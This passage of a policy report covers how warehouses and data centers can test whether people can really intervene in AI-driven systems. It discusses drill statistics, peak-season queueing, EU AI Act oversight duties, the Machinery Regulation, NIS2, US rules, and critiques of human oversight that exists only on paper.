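One failure in 60 raises the limit to 7.7%, and two raise it to about 10%. If a warehouse needs a person to step in 50 times a year, a 5% failure rate means two or three failed interventions. That may be acceptable for staffing but is clearly too many for a fire.

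A site that runs one drill a week needs nearly six years to complete 300, and by then the software and most of the staff will have changed. It therefore can't prove very high reliability through drills. It can complete 60 in 20 weeks by running three short drills a week, and it can log real interventions in the same form. Anything that has to work 999 times in 1,000 needs equipment that acts without a person, such as the scanners on the robots, which manufacturers can test far more often.

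The calculation is also valid only if the drills are independent and resemble the real event. Sixty drills with the same shift lead mostly measure how that person performs, and repeating one scenario sixty times measures how well people have learned it. The 5% figure applies only to the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant.

### Quiet days and peak season

Most sites hold drills when they can spare the output, which is when intervening is easiest. Suppose one shift lead handles all the alarms, and each takes two minutes on average. Three alarms arrive per hour on a quiet day, compared with 24 per hour in December. The queueing formula used earlier for remote assistants gives the following results.

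| | Quiet day | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms an hour | 3 | 24 |
| Share of time the shift lead is busy | 10% | 80% |
| Average wait before an alarm gets attention | 13 seconds | 8 minutes |
| Alarms that wait more than five minutes | 1% | 49% |

With eight times as many alarms, the average wait is 36 times as long. If an intervention fails whenever the wait passes five minutes, this site has a 53% chance of passing all 60 drills when they are held on quiet days, but about half of the drills would fail if they were held in December.

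A real peak is worse in ways the formula leaves out. Temporary workers have never seen a drill, everyone is tired, and there is no spare capacity to catch up afterward. A site should therefore count peak drills separately. If it has held none, it can't use its 60 successful drills from quiet periods to set an upper limit on the failure rate in December.

Managers won't agree to stop a zone in the busiest week, and they are probably right, but some drills barely reduce output. The controller can plant one wrong recommendation, or phone the person with authority at seven in the evening and time the answer. In October, once the temporary staff have been hired, the site can also replay last December's alarms on a simulator at their original pace.

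### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply AI systems it classes as high-risk to design them so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text of this rule as amended in July 2026. The supplier can build some of the oversight measures into the product and leave others to the customer.

The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, watch for faults and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar control that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". The supplier must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a small advisory tool needs less than a system that acts by itself.

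Under Article 26, the customer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together the two articles cover most of what a dispatcher or technician needs in order to act, but they set no time limits or success rates. The only number in Article 14 is the two people who must confirm certain biometric identifications. A supplier could therefore comply with a stop button that takes five minutes to reach, unless a court or regulator decided that this wasn't effective.

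Technical standards should eventually fill some of this gap. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have since published one standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

### When the AI counts as high-risk

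Much of the software in warehouses and data centers will fall outside these rules. For a data center, the relevant category is AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure. The European Commission's page of examples, *Critical Infrastructure*, lists an AI system that controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing center as part of this category. The page excludes software that predicts network load, manages trouble tickets or optimizes the service.

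The category is narrower still because it depends on who uses the system. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the draft guidelines cover only operators that a government has designated as "critical entities" under a separate directive. The same fire alarm software would not be high-risk under this heading in a data center whose operator lacks that designation.

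AI cooling control is a borderline case. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, says in its preamble that software meant solely to optimize performance has no safety function. But the new definition of a safety component also includes one whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* also says that the consequences of a malfunction can be enough. A program that saves energy within limits set by independent local controls is probably not a safety component. If a program is the only thing that keeps a battery room from overheating, its supplier should assume it is one, at least when the customer is a critical entity.

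For warehouses, the more important category is work allocation. It covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers, and AI used to "allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics", as worded in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The European Commission's *Employment* gives the example of a logistics company whose scheduler ranks workers by punctuality, past refusals and managers' ratings, and assigns the best shifts to those at the top. This scheduler is high-risk, but a system that tracks parcels and reports likely labeling errors to an employee is not.

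Staffing software like Amazon's may fall outside the high-risk category if it treats workers as interchangeable, which Amazon's managers complained it did. Adding each worker's speed or physical limits in response could bring the product into that category. The supplier should know this before making the change, but it isn't a reason to leave the data out, because software that ignores these differences can treat people unfairly.

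The examples come from draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026, which could still change. The guidelines matter to American companies too, because a US company that uses AI to allocate tasks to workers in the EU may be directly subject to the Act, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

### Dates

The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the July amendments postponed them, mainly because the standards and national authorities weren't ready.

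| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| January 20, 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| December 2, 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk uses such as work allocation and critical infrastructure |
| August 2, 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in other regulated products, and matching new rules for AI in machinery |

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The European Union amendments clarify that the exemption covers a type and model, not just a single unit. A supplier that sells one copy of a scheduler in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design for years without meeting Article 14. However, if retraining a model counts as a significant change, few AI products will stay exempt for long.

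### Machinery and continuity

Warehouse robots are machinery, and since the July amendments Article 14 no longer applies to machinery directly. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. Driverless trucks come under EU vehicle approval law, and most of the AI Act does not apply to them either.

The Machinery Regulation already requires autonomous mobile machines to have, where relevant, a supervisory function that lets a person remotely receive information from the machine and stop it, restart it or move it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate unless this function is active. This guarantees a working stop but makes the supervision link a potential single point of failure, so a site that buys such robots should include the link in its drills.

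The EU's NIS2 directive, Directive 2022/2555, comes closest to requiring the drills themselves. Article 21 requires the companies it covers to have backup management, disaster recovery and crisis management, and procedures for assessing whether their measures work. A more detailed regulation from 2024 requires providers of cloud and data center services to test their continuity plans and backups at planned intervals. Companies must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Senior managers must approve the measures, and governments must be able to hold those managers liable.

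NIS2 covers mostly medium-sized and large companies in listed sectors, including data center services, parcel delivery and wholesale food distribution. It may not cover a clothing retailer's own warehouse, and it doesn't list data centers that companies run only for themselves. A test under NIS2 can also succeed without a person overriding anything, because the directive is about keeping services and data safe rather than who makes decisions.

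### The United States

No US federal law imposes a general duty like Article 14's on companies. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which enforces workplace safety, has no standard specifically for robots. It relies on employers' general duty to protect workers from recognized serious hazards and on rules for particular dangers. The lockout rule, for example, requires employers to have a procedure for cutting off a machine's energy before anyone services it. The rule is narrow, but unlike many oversight rules, it requires employers to check at least once a year whether people follow the procedure.

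States set much of the law on driverless trucks. Texas requires commercial operators to get state authorization, to declare that a vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition if its driving system fails, and to give first responders a plan for dealing with the vehicle. It does not set a minimum number of remote assistants or a maximum time for them to answer. Federal law does not require ordinary commercial data centers to hold failure drills, though banks and other regulated customers may demand them by contract. A US warehouse or depot that wants proof that people can intervene therefore has to ask for it in its own contracts and set its own targets.

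### Oversight on paper

Critics argue, with good support, that these duties produce documents and a person to blame without giving people more control. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green compared 41 policies with research on how people use algorithms. Green concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require, and that the policies make it easier to adopt flawed software by creating a false sense of security.

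In Poland, software once sorted unemployed people into categories that determined what help they got, and job center staff could change the result. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil rights group, reported that staff did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. The low rate could mean the software was nearly always right, but staff also had little time and may have feared having to justify a change. The European Commission gives a similar example of a ride-hailing platform where oversight "exists formally" but appeals rarely change anyone's pay.

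Training duties can be equally empty. Since July 2026, EU law has required companies in the EU to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but it says they don't have to guarantee any specific level of understanding. Yusifli, a legal scholar, argues that the AI Act's origins in product safety leave it poorly suited to the unequal power between employers and workers. A shift lead has little real authority to override the software if they expect a reprimand for doing so, even if the law allows it.

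The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a person who had little control over a system takes the blame for its failure, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Article 14 could encourage this. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that if the technology causes harm, it will matter how closely the person in charge followed the supplier's instructions.

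The best reply is that companies can measure how well people intervene, so nobody has to take the paperwork on trust. If a harmful change reaches every server in four minutes, and the company's own drills show that engineers take seven minutes to stop one, an investigator has good grounds to blame the design rather than the engineer on duty. Green's own proposal would likewise require agencies to show evidence that oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

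A company that picks its own drill dates will pick easy ones, so the auditor should choose the date and scenario and take response times from raw logs. Even good drill results are weak evidence that people could intervene in a disaster nobody has imagined. Lawsuits are a harder problem, because plaintiffs can use a record of failed drills against the company, which gives its lawyers a reason to advise against testing. Customers and insurers can counter this by requiring drill results before they sign a contract and by treating a record with no failures as a sign of inadequate testing.
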